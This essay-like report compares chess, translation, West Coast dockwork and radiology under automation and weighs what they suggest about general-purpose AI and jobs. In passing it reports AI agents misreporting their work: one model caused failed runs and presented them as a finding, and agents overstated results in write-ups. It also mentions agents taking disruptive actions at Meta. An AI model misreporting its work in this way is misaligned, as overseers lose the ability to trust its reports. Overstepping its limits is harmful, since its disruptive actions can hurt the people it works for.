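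Engines also changed how people play. The commentator Danny King told Edmonds that players attack less because they have seen machines escape from positions that looked lost, and now respect their opponents' defensive chances far more. According to The Spectator, fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, compared with three-quarters in one 20-game match of an earlier era. Audiences put up with the draws, and Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's programmers, thinks engines have made chess a better spectator sport because an ordinary fan can see who is winning and wait for a mistake.

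### Why a contest can keep its people

People watch a title match to find out which of two players will win, so a stronger machine is no substitute for either of them. Someone buying a translated manual wants to read it, and an equally good machine translation gives them everything they are paying for.

Defenders of human chess often said that people still hold footraces although cars are faster. Kasparov calls the analogy spurious because cars do not help anyone run faster, while engines change how well people play. He is right about the players, but the comparison still works for the audience, and prize money depends on the audience.

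A contest has two other advantages. Its organisers own the title and can refuse entry to machines, whereas a translators' association cannot stop a client from using a program. The players also work in public, so spectators can be fairly sure that a person chose the moves. Translators work out of sight, so a reader willing to pay more for a human translation has no such assurance.

Contests between people protect few jobs, because millions of spectators can watch the same two players. A hospital could not use public contests to keep 50 radiologists employed.

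### Correspondence chess after it allowed engines

Correspondence chess let players use engines, and wins became rarer in strong events. Jon Edwards won a North American invitational event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, but he won the world final that ended in 2022 with only two more. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes strong events that now end without a single win.

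In November 2023, when the 33rd correspondence chess world final had produced 55 draws, players discussed it in a forum thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023). One thought the only win might come from someone copying the engine's move wrongly, and another suggested it might come from a withdrawal. In the end, every win in that final came against a player who had died.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) could not have enforced a ban on engines, because nobody can supervise a player who thinks at home for days. It has instead tried to make games harder to draw. Its 2026 rules create a separate world title in Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in one of 960 arrangements. This makes memorised openings useless, but engines can analyse the new positions too.

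Another experiment changes what a draw is worth. A reader commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) explains that a player who is ahead in material when the game is drawn gets three points and the opponent gets one. They split the points equally if neither is ahead or if they agree to a draw before move 31. Karsten Müller, a German grandmaster, called the tests "quite promising". A forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), describes a tournament that starts from preset openings like those in the main engine championship, whose organisers choose risky, unbalanced positions to avoid draws.

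These measures may well produce more wins, but another reader on ChessBase objected that engines already play each other in their own championship, so nobody needs correspondence players to pair them up. Organizers of correspondence chess, unlike those of supervised tournaments, have to show that the person still matters.

### Contracts and protests by translators

The French literary translators' association, ATLF, opposes any use of AI in translation, partly because of the risk of plagiarism. It also objects to developers training models on its members' work. ATLF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) describes how little this position could do to protect the translators of Harlequin romances.

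In December 2025 a translator reported that Harlequin's French publisher, part of HarperCollins, had abruptly ended their collaboration. ATLF, the French association of literary translators, asked others to come forward and concluded that at least two series, Azure and Black Rose, had stopped giving work to their regular translators, some of whom had been there for decades. The publisher was using an outside company, Fluent Planet, which offered those translators post-editing at a third of the rate for translation.

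ATLF and a collective called En chair et en os ("In the flesh") responded with a press release, *Bradage de la traduction, plan social invisible* (ATLF, 2025). A "plan social" is the redundancy plan that French employers must draw up for large layoffs, but that freelancers do not get. Publishers, booksellers' groups and several unions signed in support, the press covered the story widely, and romance readers protested.

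Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026) reports that HarperCollins France replied that it was only "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, whose experienced translators used AI for part of their work, and that no series had been translated by machine alone. This does not contradict the translators, who had complained about post-editing and its price. Publishers Weekly's later *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated* reports that the division stopped using many of its translators in January 2026 in favour of AI tools and freelance post-editors. The protest embarrassed the publisher but does not seem to have changed its plans.

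ATLF did better in a dispute over webtoons, comics drawn for phone screens, where its members owned rights that the other side needed. Two platforms were publishing translations without having acquired the rights from the translators. After months of negotiation, the association's lawyer helped draft a contract to correct this. Copyright gave these translators a claim on work they had already done, whereas Harlequin's translators had no comparable claim on books that had not yet been translated.

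Public money may give translators more influence. France's national book centre, the CNL, subsidises translations only if the publisher pays at least 24 euros per page of 1,300 characters. In April 2025 ATLF asked the CNL to also refuse subsidies for books translated with AI. The association also supports a bill, due before the Senate in April 2026, under which AI developers would be presumed to have used a protected work in training unless they could show otherwise. ATLF and the main publishers' association were due to resume talks that spring on revising their 2012 code of practice, with AI on the agenda.

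American literary translators have tried to get similar protection through contracts. In June 2023 the Authors Guild (2023), a writers' organisation, added a clause to its model contracts that requires the author's written consent before a publisher uses an AI translation. The clause protects translators only if authors refuse, and an author whose book would otherwise never appear in Danish has a good reason to agree. The guild's *Translator Book Contract* protects translators directly by freeing them from any obligation to use generative AI or work from machine-generated text.

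Publishers decide whether to accept such clauses, as the Authors Guild's *AI Model Clauses* acknowledges. PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing* explains that translators find it hard to insist because, as freelancers, they have no collective bargaining rights, so no organisation can demand even a minimum rate for them. Persuasion can still work, but slowly compared with the pace of change in machine translation. In the guild's surveys, the share of translators who always or usually kept the copyright in their work rose from 66 per cent in 2017 to 73 per cent in 2022.

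Translators of manuals, contracts and other non-literary texts have fewer institutions supporting them. In France, some of them formed a collective, IA-lerte générale, which uses social media and technology events to publicise their clients' good and bad practices.

### The dockworkers' bargain

On 18 October 1960, the longshoremen who loaded and unloaded ships on the American West Coast agreed to let their employers bring in machines. Their union, the ILWU, could shut every port from San Diego to Seattle and had won rules that kept more men at work than the job needed.

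Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979) describes the longshoremen's work rules. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to touch the dock, where the men unloaded the pallet and restacked the cargo before it went aboard. No sling could carry more than 2,100 pounds. Eight men worked in each ship's hold, and by custom four rested while the other four worked. The union saw that trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from the ships, and feared that the government might step in if the union refused all change. In 1957 it decided informally to let employers buy out what it regarded as its members' property rights in the rules.

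The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which the Pacific Maritime Association signed for the employers, set the final terms. Employers could change working methods, use labour-saving devices and cut the minimum crew in the hold to four men. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator ruled. The union could still object to unsafe work and to "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an excessive load on an individual worker.

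In return, the employers paid five million dollars a year for five and a half years, on top of 1.5 million already collected, for a total of 29 million. About three-fifths of the yearly sum went on early retirement, lump sums at retirement and death benefits. The rest guaranteed a minimum weekly income, but only when machines, not a fall in trade, had reduced the work. For each day of an illegal stoppage, the employers could withhold up to 13,650 dollars, one day's share of the five million.

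The employers probably gained more from the deal than the men did. Keesling cites an estimate that by 1966 they had gained $120 million net, about four times what they had paid. No fully registered man lost his job, because the agreement ruled out layoffs. Trade grew so fast that average hours never fell below the guaranteed 35 a week, and the men divided the unused guarantee money, receiving $1,223 each.

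The union gave up the income guarantee in the 1966 contract, just before its members would have needed it. The contract focused on persuading older men to retire, offering 13,000 dollars to anyone aged 62 or over who had served 25 years. Men who delayed retirement in the hope of a better offer lost 83.33 dollars for every month they stayed, up to 3,000 dollars. Shipping companies then moved their cargo into containers, which machines could lift whole.

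| | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, millions | 23.8 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Cargo handled per hour, compared with 1960 | 1 | About 1.4 times | 5.6 times |

Longshoremen moved about 2.8 times as much cargo in 1977 as in 1960, but they moved 5.6 times as much per hour, so their total hours halved. For the first six years, they had been in much the same position as radiologists are now, with demand growing faster than productivity.

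In July 1971 Pacific Coast longshore workers began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days, largely over who would pack the containers and how much income the men would be guaranteed. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 1974, describes the settlement. It guaranteed fully registered men pay for 36 hours a week and probationary men 18. Employers were to pay a tax of one dollar per ton on containers that other workers had packed near the ports, but a judge struck it down a day after it took effect.

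The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). Most of the decline came from retirement and limits on hiring. The 1960 agreement covered only fully registered men, so probationary workers, casual workers and people who would have joined later got nothing for the jobs that disappeared.

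Those who stayed did very well. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). The association now pays more than 16,400 union members, about as many as in 1958, and its pay guarantee covers registered workers who cannot get full-time work because of technology, according to its page on wages and benefits. These figures come from the employers, who have an interest in appearing generous. The union still opposes automation, and its resistance helped delay a new contract in 2023, according to Air Freight News (2023).

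The longshoremen could sell their work rules because employers needed to be free of them. LIFFE's members also held a valuable right, to trade on the floor, but they gave up ownership of the exchange only in 1999, after trading in Bund futures had moved to Frankfurt. Freelance translators have no comparable rules or rights to sell.

### How many radiologists to train

Radiology's institutions carried on much as before. Professional bodies told their members that AI would not replace them, and American programmes kept adding training places. Some students turned away from the profession, but too few to stop it from growing.

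Five years without trainees would have left a gap of up to 6,000 radiologists, about a sixth of the number practising in 2023. If the programmes reopened with 20 per cent more places than before, they would train about 240 extra people a year and need 25 years to close the gap.

Someone deciding about a training place in 2016 could not know any of this, but could still compare the two mistakes. Suppose that wrongly cutting a place leaves hospitals one radiologist short for ten years, and that wrongly keeping it means a doctor displaced by machines loses five years retraining in another specialty. If a year of either kind is equally bad, and p is the chance that machines will have displaced radiologists by the time the trainee qualifies, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) years from cutting the place and 5 × p years from keeping it.

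| Chance of displacement | Expected cost of cutting the place | Expected cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 years | 0.5 years |
| 25% | 7.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 67% | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 4.5 years |

On these invented figures, cutting the place makes sense only if displacement is more than two-thirds likely. Hinton would have been above that threshold if he had been as sure about everything else as he was about the machines. Someone who put the chance at 16 per cent, as in the earlier example, should clearly have kept the place.

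The threshold for cutting training places depends on how long a shortage would last. It rises to 75 per cent if hospitals would go without the radiologist for fifteen years, and falls to 50 per cent if they would do so for only five. Medical schools can also raise the threshold by making training easier to transfer. If a displaced radiologist could switch to another specialty in two years instead of five, cutting places would be right only above 83 per cent.

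The calculation treats displacement as all or nothing, but machines are more likely to take only part of the work, in which case a smaller cut would be right. It also adds together harms to different people, since patients suffer from a shortage while trainees lose the five years. A medical school that keeps its places open should therefore be honest with applicants about the risk.

The calculation is different for translators because a master's degree takes about two years. If a school that closes by mistake could reopen and produce graduates two years later, and a student who earns a wasted degree also loses two years, closing is the better choice once displacement is more likely than not. This makes the Middlebury Institute's decision to end its in-person courses easier to defend than a halt to radiology training would have been, provided that a school can rehire the teachers it let go.

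## Whether the cases carry over to general-purpose AI

To weigh closing a course against keeping it, a school needs some idea of how likely displacement is. Well-informed people disagree widely about this for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that do many kinds of work. Some expect most professions to follow radiology, where the work kept growing after the machines arrived. Others expect them to follow freestyle chess, where people improved on the machine's play for some years and then no longer did.

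### Two readings

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the machines can do. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

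Of the four professions, radiology fits this account best, because growing demand, insurers, payment rules and the unautomated parts of the job have kept radiologists busy. But Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing professions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want to study obstacles such as slow trials and remove the unnecessary ones. Following that advice in radiology would remove some of what protects radiologists.

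Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared software to chess in 2026 on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*. "We're already in our centaur phase for software," he said, warning that it "may be very brief". *Nothing to Check* (2026), a venture investor's essay, quotes the remark. Anthropic sells AI that writes code, so Amodei gains if employers believe him, but he also sees every day how much his own engineers still contribute.

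Both readings infer too much from their example. AI has so far saved radiologists little time, so their profession cannot show what happens when a machine takes over most of the work. Chess shows when human help stops improving a machine's play, but chess players kept their careers because officials bar engines and the public pays to watch people. Programmers have no such audience, so they will not have the same protection if AI surpasses them as engines surpassed chess players.

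Amodei was also talking about one occupation, in which an employer can adopt a new program overnight, while Kapoor and colleagues were talking about whole societies, so both could be right. They do disagree about whether one system can do a whole job, whether displaced workers have anywhere to go, how fast the machines improve, and who can check their output.

### Whether one system can do the whole job

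Herpfer, the economist who studies doctors, argued that a complex job survives until AI can do all of it. That was reassuring when each machine did one thing, but a general-purpose model can write a program, test it, write the manual and answer customers' e-mails. An employer can also use several models, so no single one has to be best at everything. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

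Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

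In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The models may have reached the October score of 65 per cent by meeting the easier criteria, so the score does not mean that 65 per cent of the work is done. They were good at coding and data analysis and worse at work that needs judgement. When Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment, the model set the answer length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

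Epoch dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with one task after another, as people no longer need to fix the results.

OpenAI's figures about its own work are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI said people were still central to developing AI.

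Freelancers are less protected from automation because their jobs bundle fewer tasks together. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI's work on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, to be at least as good as a paid professional's. According to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's account of its own index, the best score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in less than a year.

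Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, object that the projects in such tests are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job. This is a good objection for employees but a weaker one for freelancers, whose clients buy exactly this kind of project.

The number of people in a job can also fall sharply before a machine can do all of it. If a machine takes over a share s of the hours, one person can deliver 1/(1 − s) times as much. Customers then have to buy twice as much to keep everyone busy when the machine does half the work, five times as much when it does 80 per cent, and twenty times as much at 95 per cent. Herpfer's rule is therefore right about whether the job exists, but it doesn't cover how many people will have it.

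### Whether there is other work to move to

Automation left accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations, and radiologists also attend meetings, perform procedures and see patients. Some translators who lost orders found jobs in drug manufacturing or user-experience design. A translation program could not do those jobs, but a general-purpose model can do at least part of them, because much of the work is reading, writing and drawing on a computer.

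Professional bodies usually advise people to move to harder work, and in some fields this is sound. METR, which tests AI systems, has found that models do worse on software tasks that take people longer. The Remote Labor Index shows no such pattern across freelance work. Models failed at some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but completed some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A designer therefore cannot assume that longer commissions are safer from automation.

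Beginners have the fewest options for moving to other work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily list of AI news, includes a Stanford University study that found entry-level employment down 19 per cent in fields that AI affects. Employers also cut junior posts for other reasons, such as a downturn in the technology industry. But translators describe the same problem, since clients now want experience that beginners used to gain from simple orders.

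The same list includes a report that Meta abandoned a plan to become "AI-native" that would have cut some teams by 60 per cent. The report also describes agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". Meta's experience supports Kapoor and colleagues, because a large company with money and technical staff wanted to replace people and found it could not yet reorganise the work around machines.

AI also creates work, mainly directing and checking AI systems. According to Udinmwen, some leading AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. Someone who directs agents on that scale has a secure job for now, but a company needs fewer such people than it once needed programmers, unless it wants far more software than before. Demand may well rise enough as software gets cheaper, since most small firms have never been able to afford a program of their own, but no one has measured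 demand at prices this low.

### How fast the machines improve

*Nothing to Check* compares how long teams of people and machines stayed ahead of machines alone in different fields. It estimates about twenty years for chess, more than ten so far for supervised driving, and less than two for the board game Go, counting from the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The chess figure is a little high, since people had probably stopped helping in games of normal length by about 2014. The Go figure is only a guess, because nobody organised a major tournament for teams.

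According to the essay, the difference arises because chess players and drivers can say why a move is right and notice when the machine goes wrong, while Go players rely on intuition they cannot explain. The machines' rate of improvement is a simpler explanation. Suppose a person can no longer help once the machine is 400 rating points ahead. A machine that gains 25 points a year takes sixteen years to build that lead, and one that gains 200 takes two. Go programs improved much faster than chess programs had, so their human partners would have had little time to contribute even if they could have explained every move.

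Forecasting contests show how quickly a profession's lead can disappear. The website Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Too large to be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
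| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 | No |

In the middle of 2025 a professional could reasonably have thought that people's lead was growing, but within a year it had fallen from 20 points to about one. The questions change each season, so differences between neighbouring rows mean little, though this fall is too large to dismiss.

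In Wilson's results for the summer of 2026, four of the ten professionals did better than every bot. A team of all 274 bots entered trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a client who picked a bot at random would have been much worse off than one who hired a professional.

Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says that this was probably true at the time, but that the machines are now close. He had suspected that language models were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but he dropped the idea after they solved important open problems in mathematics. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success. Still, he revised his view after a year, whereas nine years passed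 between Kasparov saying "No way" and losing a match.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, scoring above the earlier trend for such models, and that new computing capacity for AI is doubling every nine months. Price matters as much as skill to an employer. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

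Kapoor and colleagues accept that progress is rapid on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

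Forecasting fits their distinction, because every question in a contest eventually has a definite answer that a program can learn from. But it also shows the weakness of relying on the distinction, since in 2025 many people would have listed political forecasting among the kinds of judgement that machines lacked.

### Who can check the output

*Nothing to Check* argues that the human role lasts longest where a person can check the machine's work. Whether experts keep that role depends on who can do the checking. Customers may pay an expert to check work that only an expert can judge, as hospitals pay radiologists, but they do not need the expert for work they can check themselves.

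Mathematics has gone furthest towards checking work without experts. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, describes an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A computer checked the proof using Lean, a language that lets a program verify every logical step. Physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased in November.

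With Lean, nobody has to trust the author of a proof, human or machine. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what physicists wanted to prove, and somebody has to understand the argument well enough to use it. This takes skill, but it is much less work than having referees check every line.

Software companies can check a lot by running tests, which is one reason to think Amodei is right about programming. But a test catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for, and designs are even harder to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It then accepted 17.9 per cent of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D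 model it was supposed to show was malformed. The judge had to open the 3D file to catch this.

Models are poor judges of their own work as well. Owen and Bye found that the agents overstated their results in their write-ups, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their output and rarely looked at it critically. For now, companies that use AI for open-ended work need someone competent to check it, which gives work to people who learn the trade well enough to do so.

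Customers who cannot follow an AI's reasoning can sometimes rely on its record instead, as with a forecasting bot that has been right about hundreds of questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder at a conference who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but founders whose bots lost money had less reason to attend and talk about it. A record is good evidence only if someone keeps it for all the contestants, as Metaculus does.

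Being the only person able to check a machine's work protects an expert only if mistakes do serious harm or someone is legally responsible for them. Many translation clients could not read the target language, so they could not judge the machine's version, but they bought it anyway because a mistake would do them little harm.

By that standard, much of software looks more like translation than radiology. Employers can use the machine without anyone's approval, tests show whether many programs work, and most mistakes can be fixed the same day. But demand for software may grow much faster than demand for translation did. Programs that control aircraft or hospital equipment are closer to radiology, because a regulator has to approve them and a fault can kill someone.

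### Signs to watch

Employment figures are a poor early warning of automation's effects, because they changed late in translation and hardly changed while demand hid those effects. Several other signs appeared earlier in the four cases.

| Sign | Where it appeared | How to look for it now |
|---|---|---|
| The person's corrections stop improving the result | Freestyle chess, by about 2014 | Give a random sample of cases to the machine alone and compare |
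| Pay per piece falls before the number of workers does | Translation agencies | Collect rates and hours, including those of the self-employed |
| New customers go elsewhere | DTB's members from outside LIFFE | Count people who never hired the profession, not only clients who left |
| Somebody else accepts the liability | The eye-scanning program IDx-DR | Watch insurers' exclusion clauses and makers' guarantees |
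| Beginners cannot find work | Translation | Track first jobs and training places |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a method that could help test whether people still add anything when they work with general-purpose AI. METR randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight. This was a small pilot with one task, and it measured how much a better model helps a person and model working together. Adding runs in which the model works alone would show whether the person still contributes, because a team can keep getting faster even if only the model is improving.

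A profession can also test AI on its own work, as Epoch AI did. Anson Ho, a researcher there, had earlier tried to get AI to do his job, and it failed at every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing real work tasks and testing AI on them regularly. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a similar way to track which parts of AI research have been automated. A translators' association could run such a test every six months with a contract, a poem and a set of subtitles. Clients should grade some of the results, because the association's members may reject work that clients would accept.

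### Who should decide

At LIFFE, the elected members of the board split evenly over whether to invest in screen trading, and the outsiders decided it. People whose income depends on the old method know most about what it does well, so an institution should hear them first. But it should not give a majority to them, to people who sell the new method, or to managers whose budgets would benefit from it. The people best placed to vote are those who would be harmed by a mistake, such as patients in a hospital, and a few people with nothing at stake.

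Such a vote matters only if the institution controls whether the machine is used, as chess federations do and translators' associations do not. A professional body should find out whether it has that control before it spends its members' money on a ban. If it does not, it can still bargain over the terms, as the dockworkers did, and it should do so early. Radiologists are in a strong position to bargain now, while hospitals are short of them, and could negotiate how much of the time that AI saves will go to teaching or to patients.

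AI companies usually know what a new model can do months before anyone else. They could help most by publishing how it performs on whole jobs, including its failures, and by letting outsiders choose the tasks and grade the results. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting that its agents fail three-quarters of hard inference tasks, but a company that does its own reporting can stop when the results look bad. The companies also decide how their programs present answers. Kay wanted a translation program to mark uncertain decisions, and the same feature would make almost any AI output easier to check.

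Governments decide who pays, who is liable and whom the statistics count. American figures on translators' pay leave out the self-employed, who seem to have lost the most, so a labour ministry that relies on such figures will notice displacement late. Governments may also have to provide the kind of income guarantee that the dockworkers won, because freelancers have no work rules to give up in exchange for one. And they should review the rules that keep a person in the process, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest for clinical trials. A rule that a doctor must read every scan may be wise in 2026 and wasteful in 2032, or the reverse if the technology performs worse than expected.

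### Steps that can be reversed

When nobody can say which interpretation is right, an institution should prefer steps it can undo. Breast-screening programmes that replace the second radiologist with AI can reverse the change if they miss more cancers, provided they still employ enough radiologists. Medicare could have ended its extra payment for computer-aided detection sooner, but the payment lasted seventeen years because it had no end date. A new payment for AI could expire after three years unless someone shows that patients have benefited.

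Universities have options between closing a department and carrying on as before. They can cut an intake by a fifth and look again the next year, or combine translation with law or medicine so that graduates have a second way to earn a living. Reopening a department after its teachers have left is much harder, which is a reason to wait before closing one, especially in medicine.

Some steps are harder to undo than they look. LIFFE built its screens a year later than it should have, but it could not get the Bund traders back once they were all in Frankfurt. Similarly, an employer that stops hiring junior programmers can start again at any time, but it will have nobody with five years' experience to check the machines' work if it hired no juniors five years earlier.
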